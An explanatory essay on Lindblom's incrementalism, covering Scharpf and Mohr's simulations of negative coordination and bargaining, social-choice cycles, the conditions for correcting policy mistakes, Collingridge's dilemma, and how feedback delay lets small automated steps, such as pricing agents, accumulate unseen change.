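In deferential adjustment, a decision maker doesn't try to influence the others either, but avoids any step that it knows would do them more than trivial harm. In the 1970s, Scharpf and the sociologist Renate Mayntz found this practice in the German federal bureaucracy. Ministries usually designed their proposals so that no other ministry would object, because the cabinet was unwilling to act on a dispute that the ministries hadn't settled. Scharpf and Mohr call the practice negative coordination. People may defer because the law obliges them to, because the others hold a veto, because they fear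 retaliation, or because they like the others. Lindblom's example was members of Congress who drop an aim because it would challenge the president's programme.

Under this rule, the first union in the example would not have asked for a pay rise, because that would have raised prices for the other nine unions. Nobody ends up worse off than in the status quo or gets caught in an endless series of moves and countermoves.

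The cost is that very little may happen. Suppose somebody proposes a change at random, and that the interests of the people affected have nothing to do with one another. The proposer likes the change, or they wouldn't propose it. Each of the others is as likely to lose from it as to gain. With two people, the chance that both accept is 1 in 2. A third person halves it to 1 in 4, and so does each person after that. With n people, the chance that everyone accepts is

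1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

which is 1 in 128 for eight people and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. People with interests in common will agree more often than this, and rivals less often.

Lindblom hoped that people who keep meeting vetoes would search harder for solutions that suit everyone. Two ministries may well do so, but twelve would need an enormous number of ideas to find a solution that suits them all, as Scharpf and Mohr point out in more general terms.

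Deferential adjustment also works badly if the status quo gets worse. In a drought, farmers who have always taken as much water as they like can veto any limit, and they will as long as they are better off without one. Under a pure veto system, the town downstream has to wait until the farmers run short too.

### Bargaining

Lindblom used "bargaining" to mean an exchange of threats and promises. His example is the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, which came out of promises exchanged by the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau, two federal agencies with rival plans for the river. Scharpf and Mohr use the word more narrowly, for one party paying another to drop its objection, which is closer to what Lindblom called compensation.

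Payment makes more agreements possible. In the highway programme from Lindblom's 1961 chapter, suppose a new road is worth $100 million to its supporters and would cost a toll-road company $30 million. Deferential adjustment would rule the road out. With payment, the supporters can give the company $30 million and still come out $70 million ahead. If the company stood to lose $130 million, they couldn't afford to compensate it, and the road would not go ahead.

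The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument, now called the Coase theorem, in 1960. If everyone affected can take part, knows what is at stake, can pay the others and can reach agreements at no cost, they will carry out every project whose total benefits exceed its total harms, and no others. This holds whether the toll company has a right to stop the road or has to pay the road's supporters not to build it, although the company is much better off with the right.

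Lindblom never mentioned the theorem, but it is probably the best argument for his view that partisans who care only about themselves can serve the general welfare. Its conditions are hard to meet, though, because reaching an agreement takes time and effort, which economists call transaction costs, and both sides have reason to exaggerate what they stand to lose.

### A test with invented payoffs

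Judging how well these methods work requires a standard of success. Lindblom doubted that anyone could set one for a real policy by looking at its results, because people disagree about the results. In his 1961 chapter, he instead judged outcomes by the process that produced them, much as economists approve of whatever a competitive market produces. By 1965, as Petković explains, he was defining whatever partisans arrive at by mutual adjustment as in the public interest.

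Taken literally, this means mutual adjustment cannot fail, so the claim that it beats central coordination becomes empty. In 1961, Lindblom had at least required the process to meet certain conditions, but he left identifying them to later research.

Scharpf and Mohr avoided the problem by inventing the payoffs. In their computer simulation, each player chooses among a few options, and every choice affects every player's payoff. The program gives each player a random payoff between 0 and 100 for each combination of choices. The payoffs work like money, so the program can add them up and players can transfer them. A method does well if it brings the group to a combination with a high total.

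Players notice when somebody else's move affects them, but they can't predict moves. Each chooses the option that would benefit them most if nobody else moved again, and the player with the most to gain moves first.

One of the games has four players, A to D, with two options each. This makes sixteen possible outcomes, which Scharpf and Mohr call cells. The table lists the ten needed to follow the play from cell 1. The second column shows the choices of A, B, C and D, in that order.

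| Cell | Options | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 69 | 46 | 18 | 153 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 97 | 29 | 52 | 0 | 178 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 73 | 25 | 37 | 0 | 135 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 73 | 76 | 99 | 38 | 286 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 48 | 23 | 79 | 98 | 248 |
| 6 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 42 | 60 | 60 | 31 | 193 |
| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 22 | 10 | 50 | 37 | 119 |
| 9 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 94 | 8 | 5 | 37 | 144 |
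| 10 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 24 | 71 | 31 | 34 | 160 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 51 | 81 | 11 | 20 | 163 |

Under parametric adjustment, A moves first because it has the most to gain, 77 points by going to cell 2. C would gain 33 by going to cell 5, D would gain 19 by going to cell 9, and B would lose by moving. A's move cuts B's payoff from 69 to 29 and D's from 18 to 0. B now has the most to gain and moves to cell 4, which gives B 76. A loses 24 points and can't recover them, because switching again would lead to cell 3, where A also gets 73. None of the others can do better by moving alone either, so the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. Its total payoff of 286 is also the highest of the sixteen cells.

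Under deferential adjustment, the players never leave cell 1. A proposes cell 2, and B and D veto it. B would also veto a move proposed by C or D. Yet all four players would be better off in cell 4. Reaching it requires both A and B to change, and either change alone would do unacceptable harm to someone.

Under bargaining, A again proposes cell 2, but this time gives B 40 points and D 18 to make up for their losses. A still has 39 points, up from the original 20. C could now gain 8 by moving to cell 6, but B would lose 9, so C would gain too little to compensate B. D could gain 16 by moving to cell 10, but A and C would lose 36 between them. B can gain 7 by moving to cell 4. This move benefits everybody, so B doesn't have to compensate anyone, and nobody can gain by moving again.

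C's failed offer suggests a weakness in this version of bargaining. Moving to cell 6 would have given A another 3 points and D another 13, so the group as a whole would have gained. The offer failed because the rules make the player who proposes a move compensate for all the losses it causes, while others who benefit contribute nothing. The failure did no harm in this game because B had a better move.

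### What happens with more players

Scharpf and Mohr warn that this game is not typical, and their larger experiments support this. They ran 100 games for each group size from two to twelve, with two options per player. Parametric adjustment reached an equilibrium in 90 games with two players, 55 with four, 30 with six and 6 with twelve. The other games cycled. In a separate series with six players, adding options also reduced the number of games that reached an equilibrium, from 24 with two options to 4 with five. The 24 and the earlier 30 come from the same kind of game, so the difference between them gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance.

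Of 60 games with three players and three options, 28 reached an equilibrium. The outcome was usually better than the starting point, with a higher total in 23 of those games and a lower total in five.

The scoring is rather hard on parametric adjustment, however, because the program put players who never settled back at the status quo. Scharpf and Mohr admit that this rule is arbitrary. Players who started in the worst cell and kept moving were better off in any other cell they passed through. Lindblom wrote that adjustment ties the decisions of different groups together whether or not they tend towards an equilibrium. A city whose agencies keep revising their plans to fit one another may be doing fairly well, although residents who have to plan around those revisions might disagree.

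The next table shows the average gains from deferential adjustment and bargaining, on a scale where 0 is the worst total in the game and 1 is the best. Scharpf and Mohr started some games from the worst cell and others from a random one. A random cell is on average about halfway up the scale, so the average gain from there could not be much more than 0.5.

| Method and starting point | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
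|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential, random start | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bargaining, random start | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Deferential, worst start | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Bargaining, worst start | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The first row mostly reflects how unlikely it is that a move benefits everyone. With two options, each player has only one move to propose. In the simulation, the chance that at least one possible first move from a random start would benefit everyone is about 19% with four players, 3% with eight and 0.3% with twelve.

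Bargaining does better but runs into the same problem with a few more players. With twelve players, a typical move harms five or six of the other eleven by about 33 points each, roughly 180 points in total, while the player making it can never gain more than 100. The players who benefit from the move gain about as much as the losers lose, but they contribute nothing toward compensating them.

The figures for twelve players who start from the worst cell are harder to explain. Most changes from there should please most players, so the fall from 0.35 to 0.02 looks too steep.

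These results are evidence against one of Lindblom's more daring proposals. Governments usually put closely connected problems under one agency, but in 1961 Lindblom suggested that they should sometimes divide such problems among separate agencies, which would then adjust to one another. In the simulation, where everything is connected, this could work for two or three agencies, but with six, parametric adjustment mostly fails to settle.

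Real governments have an easier task than the simulated players, because most agencies hardly affect most others. Scharpf and Mohr deliberately had every player affect every other, reasoning that a method that works under those conditions will work more easily elsewhere. But a method that fails with twelve fully connected players might still work for a hundred agencies that each affect only two or three others.

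Real partisans are also connected in patterns, which random payoffs leave out. Bendor and Moe (1985) simulate one such pattern, a loop of influence, in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*. A consumer protection agency decides how much of its budget to spend on enforcing the rules. Enforcement benefits consumers and hurts businesses, and both groups reward or punish 101 legislators, who then vote to raise or cut the agency's budget by up to 10%. Each participant repeats a change that worked last time and reverses one that didn't, without calculating a best strategy. Harm to consumers eventually affects the agency through its budget, whereas a player who harms another in Scharpf and Mohr's games has no particular reason to expect harm in return.

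### Small coalitions

When everything in a problem is connected, the best solution would come from all the players planning together and sharing the proceeds. Scharpf and Mohr call this positive coordination. It takes a lot of work, because eight players with three options each have 6,561 outcomes to compare, and 28 pairs of players have to agree on what is fair. In deferential adjustment, the player with a proposal only has to check with the seven others.

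Searching openly for the best joint plan also needs trust, because people who do it reveal how much they want the plan, and a partner who hides their own preferences can take advantage. In the four-player game, C and D could together gain 113 points if C moved to cell 5, but D would get 80 of them. C might also object that it could wait for the others to reach cell 4, where it would get 99 points instead of 79. D might threaten to prevent this, and C might not believe the threat.

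A smaller coalition is easier to negotiate, but it may harm outsiders. In two of three games that Scharpf and Mohr describe, enlarging a coalition from two members to three lowered the total payoff for all eight players, because the members gained at the others' expense. When outsiders could respond only by parametric adjustment, their countermoves undid much of what the coalition achieved, and play often did not reach a stable outcome.

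Scharpf and Mohr got much better results when the coalition needed the outsiders' consent and could compensate them for it. In games with eight players and three options, coalitions of two or three brought the group's total to between two thirds and three quarters of what all eight could have achieved together. The results were almost equally good from a random start and from the worst one. This is the study's most encouraging finding, but a random start is already about halfway up the scale, so the gain from there is smaller than the fractions suggest.

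A coalition can do this because it can make several changes at once. Three players acting separately can reach six new outcomes, two each, but together they can reach 26. In the four-player game, A and B could have gone straight from cell 1 to cell 4, and nobody would have vetoed it.

Without payment, the result depended heavily on the starting point. From the worst possible start, a coalition of two or three of the eight players could find changes that nobody opposed, but from a random start it took five or six to make a noticeable difference. So vetoes do the least damage when almost everybody is unhappy, which fits the way countries sometimes pass reforms in a crisis after failing to pass them for years.

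The program's coalitions grew by adding the player whose interests fitted best with those of the existing members. Scharpf and Mohr found that if outsiders had a veto, it would have been better to recruit opponents. They compare this with Bismarck's criss-crossing alliances, which his successors found too hard to manage and replaced with a bloc of friends. Lindblom had noticed a gentler version of the same effect in politics in 1961, when he suggested that the search for allies pushes leaders to redefine what their group wants to fit what others want.

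The effort a coalition needs to search for an agreement grows exponentially with its size, but it stays well below the effort needed for an agreement among everyone as long as the coalition includes fewer than half the players. AI agents might make negotiation easier, which could make larger coalitions practical.

### What the good result depends on

The simulation supports a narrower version of Lindblom's optimism. Partisans can do well without a coordinator, but only under conditions that he mostly left vague. The four-player game helps show what each condition contributes.

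Power has to be spread out. Each of the four players controls only its own option. If A controlled all four options, it would choose a cell that gave it 97 and ignore the other players.

Unless there are very few players in total, a small group has to be willing to plan together and share the gains. Otherwise the group has to proceed by single moves, and deferential adjustment leaves the four players in cell 1 although they would all prefer cell 4.

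The players also need a prior rule that nobody may make another player worse off without consent. Without it, A could simply move to cell 2 and leave D with nothing. The rule doesn't come from the bargaining, although Scharpf and Mohr think it could develop over a long history of dealings. In the German ministries, it rested on the cabinet's refusal to approve disputed proposals. In the European Union of the early 1990s, the Commission could work out a proposal with a few interested states, but nearly every other state could veto it in the Council.

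Such a rule protects whatever people currently have, whether or not they got it fairly. It also means that coordination without a coordinator still needs somebody, or some settled custom, to stop partisans from ignoring one another's rights. Lindblom never claimed that partisans could do without any rules.

Communication has to be honest and free of charge. The program gives players true information about one another's losses, and those who could veto a move accept compensation exactly equal to their losses. Scharpf and Mohr acknowledge that this isn't realistic. A has 77 points available to compensate the others for the move to cell 2, and their true losses total 58. If B claimed to be losing 60 points instead of 40, A would need 78 and would give up, and B would lose its own chance of reaching cell 4.

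Finally, players have to care about their own payoffs and not about beating the others. In the bargaining example, the move from cell 2 to cell 4 gives B 7 points, D 20, A 34 and C 47. A selfish B makes the move, but a B that wants to stay ahead of its rivals refuses, because it would fall from the highest payoff in the group to the second highest. Scharpf and Mohr point to the conflicts in Northern Ireland and the former Yugoslavia as examples, and to ordinary German politics when one major party controls the Bundestag and the other controls most of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. Normal bargaining between the federal government and the states then suffers, because a good deal for the country may help the other party.

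Even if all these conditions hold, the simulation covers only situations where the group can improve on the status quo. If everyone has to accept some loss, as in a fiscal crisis, Scharpf and Mohr suspect that vetoes would do more harm than unrestrained action, but they didn't test this.

### Votes that go round in circles

Much of what Lindblom described happens in legislatures, which settle many questions by majority vote. Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a page of old graduate-student notes on the 1965 book, observes that his argument conflicts with later work in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The notes mention Kenneth Arrow, Charles Plott, Richard McKelvey, and Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast.

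A small example gives the core of the objection. Three council members have to spend a surplus on roads, housing or clinics.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Roads | Housing | Clinics |
| Member 2 | Housing | Clinics | Roads |
| Member 3 | Clinics | Roads | Housing |

Roads beat housing by two votes to one, housing beats clinics by two to one, and clinics beat roads by two to one. Whatever the council has chosen, a majority would prefer something else, so adjustment by majority vote may never end. If the council stops after two votes, whoever sets the order decides the result. A chair who wants roads can hold the vote between housing and clinics first, then put the winner, housing, against roads.

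Lindblom had accepted part of this in advance, writing in 1961 that no set of social preferences exists for government decisions to be consistent with, and that nobody should even want a consistent ranking. This is a fair reply to a critic who objects to inconsistency itself, but it doesn't address how the chair got roads by choosing the order of the votes when two of the three members preferred clinics.

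The objection applies to majority voting and, in a similar form, to parametric adjustment, where most of the larger simulated groups also cycled. It doesn't apply to deferential adjustment, because if every move has to benefit somebody and harm nobody, the group can never return to an earlier position. Bargaining with full compensation can't cycle either, because the total rises with every move. But vetoes prevent cycles by blocking nearly every move. If the council has already chosen roads, member 1 will veto any change, and if it has chosen clinics, member 3 will.

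Real legislatures don't usually cycle from one proposal to another and back. Shepsle and Weingast explained this by legislative rules, such as those that let a committee decide which proposals reach a vote. Under such rules, a committee that prefers the status quo can keep it by sending nothing to the floor, even if most members would vote for a change.

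## When a mistaken step can be noticed and undone

Partisans who vote, bargain or give way to one another will often settle on something that turns out badly. Lindblom accepted this, and defended small steps partly because people could repair the damage. In 1953, he and Robert Dahl listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism. In 1959, he wrote that a decision maker who moves by small steps "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly".

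Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, objects that Lindblom did not distinguish remedying an error from reversing it. In the highway example, the churches could remedy their loss by winning back the people who had taken to Sunday driving, but reversing the programme would have meant tearing up the roads.

### Five conditions

Whether people can correct a step depends on five conditions, and a small step can fail any of them.

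1. The effect is visible. If a city stops collecting glass, bottles pile up beside the bins within a week. If it stops inspecting gas boilers, a few more homes fill with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, and the residents may blame their headaches on the weather.
2. The effect appears soon enough. Many school authorities in the 1950s approved asbestos as cheap fireproofing. The diseases it causes usually take decades to develop, and by then builders had put it into thousands of schools.
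3. People can trace the effect to the step. A town introduces free school breakfasts, smaller classes and a new reading scheme in the same September. Reading scores rise, but nobody can tell which of the three to keep.
4. Somebody has the standing and the motive to object. Suppose a pension office rounds every monthly payment down to the nearest dollar. Each pensioner loses about $6 a year, which is hardly worth a letter, but a million pensioners lose $6 million. A town downstream of a polluting factory has plenty of motive, but if the factory is in another country, the town has no vote there.
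5. People can reverse the step at a tolerable cost. Lindblom's example from 1965 was a traffic engineer who makes some streets one-way to relieve congestion. Workers can turn the signs round in an afternoon. But Pal points out that even small decisions acquire passionate supporters, and the engineer would have to face the shopkeepers who like the new arrangement.

Reversing a mistake requires all five conditions, but remedying it is sometimes possible without the third, as it was for the churchmen. But because the cause continues, the churchmen have to win people back every year.

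Governments can deliberately improve some of these conditions. Fumagalli (2025), in *Institutionalized Policy Evaluation within the Democratic System*, describes official platforms where experts, trade unions, lobby groups and sometimes ordinary citizens can recommend that a government revise or cancel a law. These platforms give more people a formal way to seek changes, though not necessarily a motive to use it. Timing is harder to fix. Kattel, in *How Do Governments Learn?*, observes that by the time a rigorous evaluation arrives, the policymakers who needed it have almost certainly moved on.

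### Harm that gives no warning

The political theorist Robert Goodin objected that trial and error fails when harm is delayed or begins only past a threshold. Asbestos is an example of delayed harm, and a lake can illustrate a threshold.

Suppose that a lake stays clear as long as farms wash no more than 100 tonnes of phosphorus into it a year. Above that, algae take over and persist until the load falls below 75 tonnes. The county starts at 60 tonnes and allows 5 more each year. For eight years the lake stays clear, and every year the officials can truthfully report that the last step did no harm. The ninth step takes the load to 105 tonnes and the lake turns green. Cancelling that step alone doesn't clear the lake, because the county has to undo seven of the nine steps to bring the load below 75 tonnes.

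Small steps are misleading in this case, because eight harmless results make the ninth step look safer than it is. If nobody has studied lakes, a defender of Lindblom could fairly reply that a planner wouldn't have known where the threshold was either. But if somebody has, the county would learn more from a week in a library than from eight years of trials. Measuring the phosphorus as well as looking at the water would also help. Both remedies fit the broad strategic analysis that Lindblom recommended in 1979. Simple incremental analysis would miss the problem, because it only compares the next 5 tonnes with none.

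Lustick's *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980) generalised this kind of criticism. Organisation theorists had recommended decentralisation, small steps and market-like coordination as the rational response to complex problems. Lustick set out four conditions that make this approach less useful, which he argued were already implicit in the logic of muddling through, and used them to explain why some organisations facing complex problems still become centralised and planned. Lindblom had called in 1961 for this kind of research into when the method does better or worse than the alternative.

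One of Lustick's points, according to Pal, is that incrementalism becomes less likely when one set of actors has disproportionate control over decisions. The same imbalance makes mistakes harder to correct. If fertiliser companies control the county board, it can ignore swimmers who object to the green water. *Lindblom's lament* describes Lindblom's concern, in *Inquiry and Change* (1990), that society makes people less competent at inquiry than they need to be. By then, Pal reports, Lindblom thought that business elites benefited from this and encouraged it. This lack of competence hinders correction at an earlier stage, because people who have learned not to question a policy won't object when it fails.

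### The railway at Ithaca

In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only all-weather way to reach Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus whenever they could. The line lost money, and the railway closed it in May 1959. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the travellers were dismayed, although both they and the railway had acted rationally. In 1966, Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions".

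Suppose the line loses $60,000 a year, and 5,000 households would each pay $20 a year, on top of any fares, to know that the train will be there in a snowstorm. Together they value that assurance at $100,000 a year, so the line is worth keeping. But households can only buy tickets, and on a dry day in June the sensible choice is to drive. Each household is deciding about a single trip, but the railway uses the total number of trips to judge whether people want the line to exist.

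The critics Scharpf and Mohr mention, who equated incrementalism itself with Kahn's tyranny, went too far. The travellers weren't choosing between policies, whereas an official using Lindblom's method would at least have compared the existing service with, say, a train three days a week in summer. The city could also have acted as a partisan and paid the $60,000. Kahn's argument still exposes a weakness, because Lindblom allowed each participant to ignore important consequences provided somebody else attended to them. In Ithaca nobody was responsible for the line as a whole until the railway closed it. Although the effect was then visible at once and everyone knew the cause, the five conditions were of little use because people had already bought cars.

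### The keyboard

Small decisions can take away something people already had, as happened to Kahn's travellers, and they can also lock people into an arrangement. The economist Paul David's 1985 study made the QWERTY keyboard the standard illustration of path dependence, the idea that early events can narrow people's choices long afterwards.

The mechanism is increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Suppose a keyboard layout is worth 1 point to a typist for every 10% of offices that use it, because a common layout makes it easier to find a job. A new layout is worth 3 extra points because it is faster. If 80% of offices use the old layout and 20% use the new one, the old one is worth 8 points and the new one 2 + 3 = 5, so no typist switches to the new one. If everyone switched together, each would get 13 points, compared with 10 if everyone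 used the old one. If the two layouts had come out at the same time and split the market equally, the new one would have been worth 8 points to the old one's 5, and it would have won.

So the same product succeeds or fails depending on when it arrives. For Pierson (2000), the central lesson of increasing returns for political science is that when something happens matters as well as what happens. Railway gauges are a good example from public policy. The Australian colonies of New South Wales and Victoria built their railways with different track widths in the 1850s, and no single-gauge line connected Sydney and Melbourne until 1962.

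Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, challenged the keyboard story in 1990, arguing that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor and that August Dvorak had been involved in some of the tests that favoured it. If they are right, QWERTY may be about as good as any other layout, and the example shows only that people stick to a standard. The railway gauge example doesn't depend on this dispute, because passengers and freight had to change trains at the border whichever width was better.

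Path dependence creates a tension between two of Lindblom's claims. He held in 1979 that small steps can add up to a large change, and sometimes bring one in covertly, but he also held that small steps are easy to undo. Pal accepts that both could be true in principle, but thinks that in practice going back gets harder as the steps accumulate, even one step at a time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

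New technologies combine these difficulties. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily control a technology when it is new, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Of the five conditions, a new technology therefore fails the one on the visibility of effects, while an old technology fails the one on the cost of reversal.

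For example, Callander and Martin (2016) note in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* that the spread of cars in the early twentieth century caused an epidemic of traffic deaths in American cities, which the existing traffic rules weren't designed to handle. Everybody agreed that thousands of dead children were a disaster, but by then drivers had political power, and the new traffic laws favored them over pedestrians.

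The dilemma is more severe for some issues than for others, which is the main point of the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The article treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it as separate requirements, and argues that the tension between them varies from issue to issue. Two cases in USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* show how much. Engineers replaced a type of door latch that was endangering lives after an outcry in the media. Overuse of antibiotics, however, has bred resistant bacteria that public pressure cannot remove.

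Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that people can correct instead of trying to predict the harms. Genus and Stirling think later writers have taken up only part of this advice. Besides watching for errors, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open, prefer technologies that still work tolerably despite mistakes, and avoid depending on a few very large units.

This kind of flexibility costs money. Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can build one large plant for $5 billion, or twenty small ones, two a year, at $300 million each, for a total of $6 billion. If the forecast is right, building the small plants wastes $1 billion. If demand stops growing at 600 megawatts, the company can stop after twelve small plants, having spent $3.6 billion, whereas the large plant would already be more than half built.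 The company can also learn from the first small plant before it designs the tenth.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, two American political scientists, argued in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) that dangerous technologies had done less harm than people might have expected because of a more careful form of trial and error. In later work, some of it with Collingridge, Woodhouse called this intelligent trial and error. It relies partly on flexible projects.

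A protective limit keeps an error small enough to survive. Regulators didn't know how often a nuclear reactor would fail, so they required a strong building around it. When the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, that building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and the industry could learn from the accident.

The other is deliberate learning, which means paying for tests that look for errors before they turn up by themselves. In 1976 the American government required strict containment for federally funded experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers then tested the risks and found them smaller than they had feared, and the government relaxed the rules in stages. This reverses the usual order of small steps, because the scientists started from a cautious position and moved towards the risky one, so their ignorance delayed their work instead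 of harming anyone's health.

Somebody has to imagine a harm before they can set a limit to protect against it. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable, which were the dangers people thought to test for. Two chemists worked out only in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A limit on the total quantity would have helped, but it would have looked absurd in 1930.

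### Why standing still is also a step

Despite all this, inaction isn't the safe choice, because the world changes around a policy that stays the same. Lustick (2011), in *Institutional Rigidity and Evolutionary Theory*, makes the general point that institutions do change, but more slowly than life does.

Callander and Martin distinguish two ways an unchanged policy can go wrong. In drift, one group gains what another loses. A minimum wage of $10 an hour that nobody adjusts will be worth about $7.44 after ten years of 3% inflation. Low-wage employers and their workers can't agree to repair it because the employers benefit from the decline. In decay, everybody loses, as with the old traffic rules once the streets filled with cars.

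Decay gives legislators a reason to act even when they disagree about everything else, but whoever proposes the repair can use it to move policy toward their own position. In Callander and Martin's model, a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a voter whose consent it needs. Suppose policy is at 0 on a line, where the voter wants it, and the proposer wants it at 10. The voter's loss is the square of the distance from 0, plus any points lost to decay. While the policy works well, the voter rejects any move toward 10. Then circumstances change, and everybody loses 1 point. The proposer offers a repaired policy at position 1, where the voter loses 1² = 1, the same as under the unrepaired policy, and the voter accepts. After another point of decay, the voter's loss is 1 + 1 = 2, and it accepts a repair at √2, or about 1.4.

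After 25 rounds the policy is at 5, and after 100 it is at 10, the proposer's ideal. The voter has agreed to every change without ever being better off for it. The voter in this simplified version considers only the present, but policy also moves steadily towards the proposer's ideal in the full model. The result is awkward for Lindblom because the corrections are small, frequent and voluntary, yet one partisan's control of the agenda means they take policy to a place the other never wanted.

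When one side learns about decay before the other, deals can fail, presumably because the less informed side cannot tell a real problem from an excuse to demand concessions. The decay then accumulates. Callander and Martin find that this happens more when decay arrives slowly, whereas a sudden crisis gets an immediate response. This pattern resembles the calm and sudden jumps that Jones and Baumgartner found in budgets, but the cause is different.

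Decay also makes being able to reverse a policy less reassuring. If a council restores its traffic rules from ten years ago, traffic won't return to what it was then.

### Rules that nobody removes

Governments do respond to problems, but mostly by adding policies. In *On democratic intelligence and failure*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) argue that small steps become even more valuable politically as politics becomes more fragmented and policies more complex. The drawback is that, in practice, most of these steps add to the existing stock of policies. In an earlier book, *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, the same four political scientists found that governments in developed democracies create policies faster than they end them, in fields as different as environmental protection, welfare and the regulation of gambling.

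Accumulating rules can do three kinds of damage. Local officials get more rules to apply without more staff, so they fall behind or enforce only some of them. Public debate turns to politicians' tactics because the policies are too complicated for a television discussion. Evaluators find it harder to work out what any single rule does, since its effect depends on the others. Ten rules can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred rules in 4,950.

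That last effect damages the third condition for everybody. Even a small, sensible rule that is easy to repeal can make it harder to trace the effects of all the others. Li shows that partisans can produce this result while trying to correct one another. When rival governments take turns, each adds rules to offset the other's. Over time the rules cancel out, so policy ends up roughly where it began, but the complexity stays. Lindblom counted it as successful coordination when one decision counterbalanced the harm done by another. In Li's model the rules do counterbalance each other, but citizens still have to deal with both sets.

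Adam and colleagues would rather see governments invest in the capacity to administer and evaluate their existing rules than pursue sweeping deregulation. They point out that few people would want to live under the environmental laws of the 1950s. This seems right, but it still leaves ministers with more reason to add rules than to remove them, because adding a rule visibly responds to a demand, and ministers who remove one mostly hear from the people it protected.

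### Street lights and elm trees

Suppose a city with a budget of $400 million has to save $200,000, or 0.05%. It could switch off half its side-street lights after midnight, or it could stop inspecting its 10,000 elm trees for Dutch elm disease, a fungus that beetles carry from tree to tree. Both are small steps, and the council thinks each has a 20% chance of being a mistake. If either one was a mistake, the council would find out after a year and reverse the decision.

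| | Lights | Elms |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of a mistake | 20% | 20% |
| Damage if it is a mistake | $300,000 | $9 million |
| Average result over ten years | Gain of $1.58 million | Loss of $160,000 |

The council can reverse either decision after a year. If switching off the streetlights was a mistake, the city will have had a year of extra falls and burglaries before it turns them back on. If stopping the tree inspections was a mistake, beetles will have spread the fungus for a year, and even after rehiring the inspectors, the city will lose 3,000 trees before the disease is under control. Felling and replanting the trees will cost $3,000 each, or $9 million in total, and the new ones will need fifty years to grow.

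A trial in one district would work for the lights but would be much less useful for the elms, because beetles cross district boundaries.

Suppose the city makes every bus free for three months, at a cost of $5 million, 25 times that of either of the other steps. The city could still start charging again overnight if the council was willing to face passengers' objections.

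## What happens when steps come faster than feedback

The city in the elm tree example took one bad step and needed a year to learn that it was bad. With the same delay, a city that takes a new step every month will have taken twelve before it learns how the first one turned out.

Lindblom came close to this problem in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), when he answered critics who thought small steps too slow. He pointed out that the speed of change depends on how often governments act as well as on the size of each step. A quick series of small steps can transform the status quo sooner than a large once-in-a-generation reform, and he thought governments could take small steps quickly because they provoke less opposition. A carbon tax that rises by $2 a tonne every quarter reaches $40 in five years, while a government that tried to introduce the full $40 at once may still be facing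 opposition from oil companies.

This is good news for reformers, but a mistaken policy can advance just as fast. How far it gets depends on the feedback delay, a third factor that Lindblom left out. This delay is the time between a step and when the people who could correct it learn its effects.

change made before anyone can correct it = size of step × steps per year × feedback delay in years

Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by 0.25 points at each of its eight meetings a year, and inflation takes 18 months to respond. By the time the bank sees the effect of the first rise, it has raised the rate 12 times, by a total of 3 points. If the economy needed only 1 point, the bank has raised the rate three times as much as it should have, even though each step was small.

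Suppose a hotel's pricing agent adds 0.1% to the price of a $50 room every second, and the owner sees the booking figures ten minutes late. In that time the agent makes 600 increases, each of less than ten cents, which compound to about 82% and bring the price to $91.

The owner could keep the unseen change to about 3% by making the steps twenty times smaller, letting the agent act only once every 20 seconds, or getting the figures within 30 seconds. All three limit the unseen change equally, but the first two give up some of the speed the owner presumably wanted.

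The formula gives a worst case because it assumes every step goes the same way. If the agent moved the price up or down at random, 600 steps would typically leave it within 2% or 3% of where it started. A large change needs something that keeps pushing in one direction, and another program can do that. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for around $2 million. One seller's software apparently set its price at 1.27 times the other's, and the other's software set its price just below the first. Together they raised the price by about 27% a day, and it reached $23.7 million ten days later, before somebody stepped in.

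### Why late corrections overshoot

Finding out late also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose an agent that orders goods for a warehouse has had 10 pallets too many for several days. Its supervisor gets stock figures that are two days old. Every day the supervisor has the agent cut the stock by some share of the surplus in the latest figures. The table shows the surplus for three supervisors who cut by different shares, with shortages as negative numbers.

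| Share corrected each day | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | 10 | 40 | −70 |
| Half | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| A fifth | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

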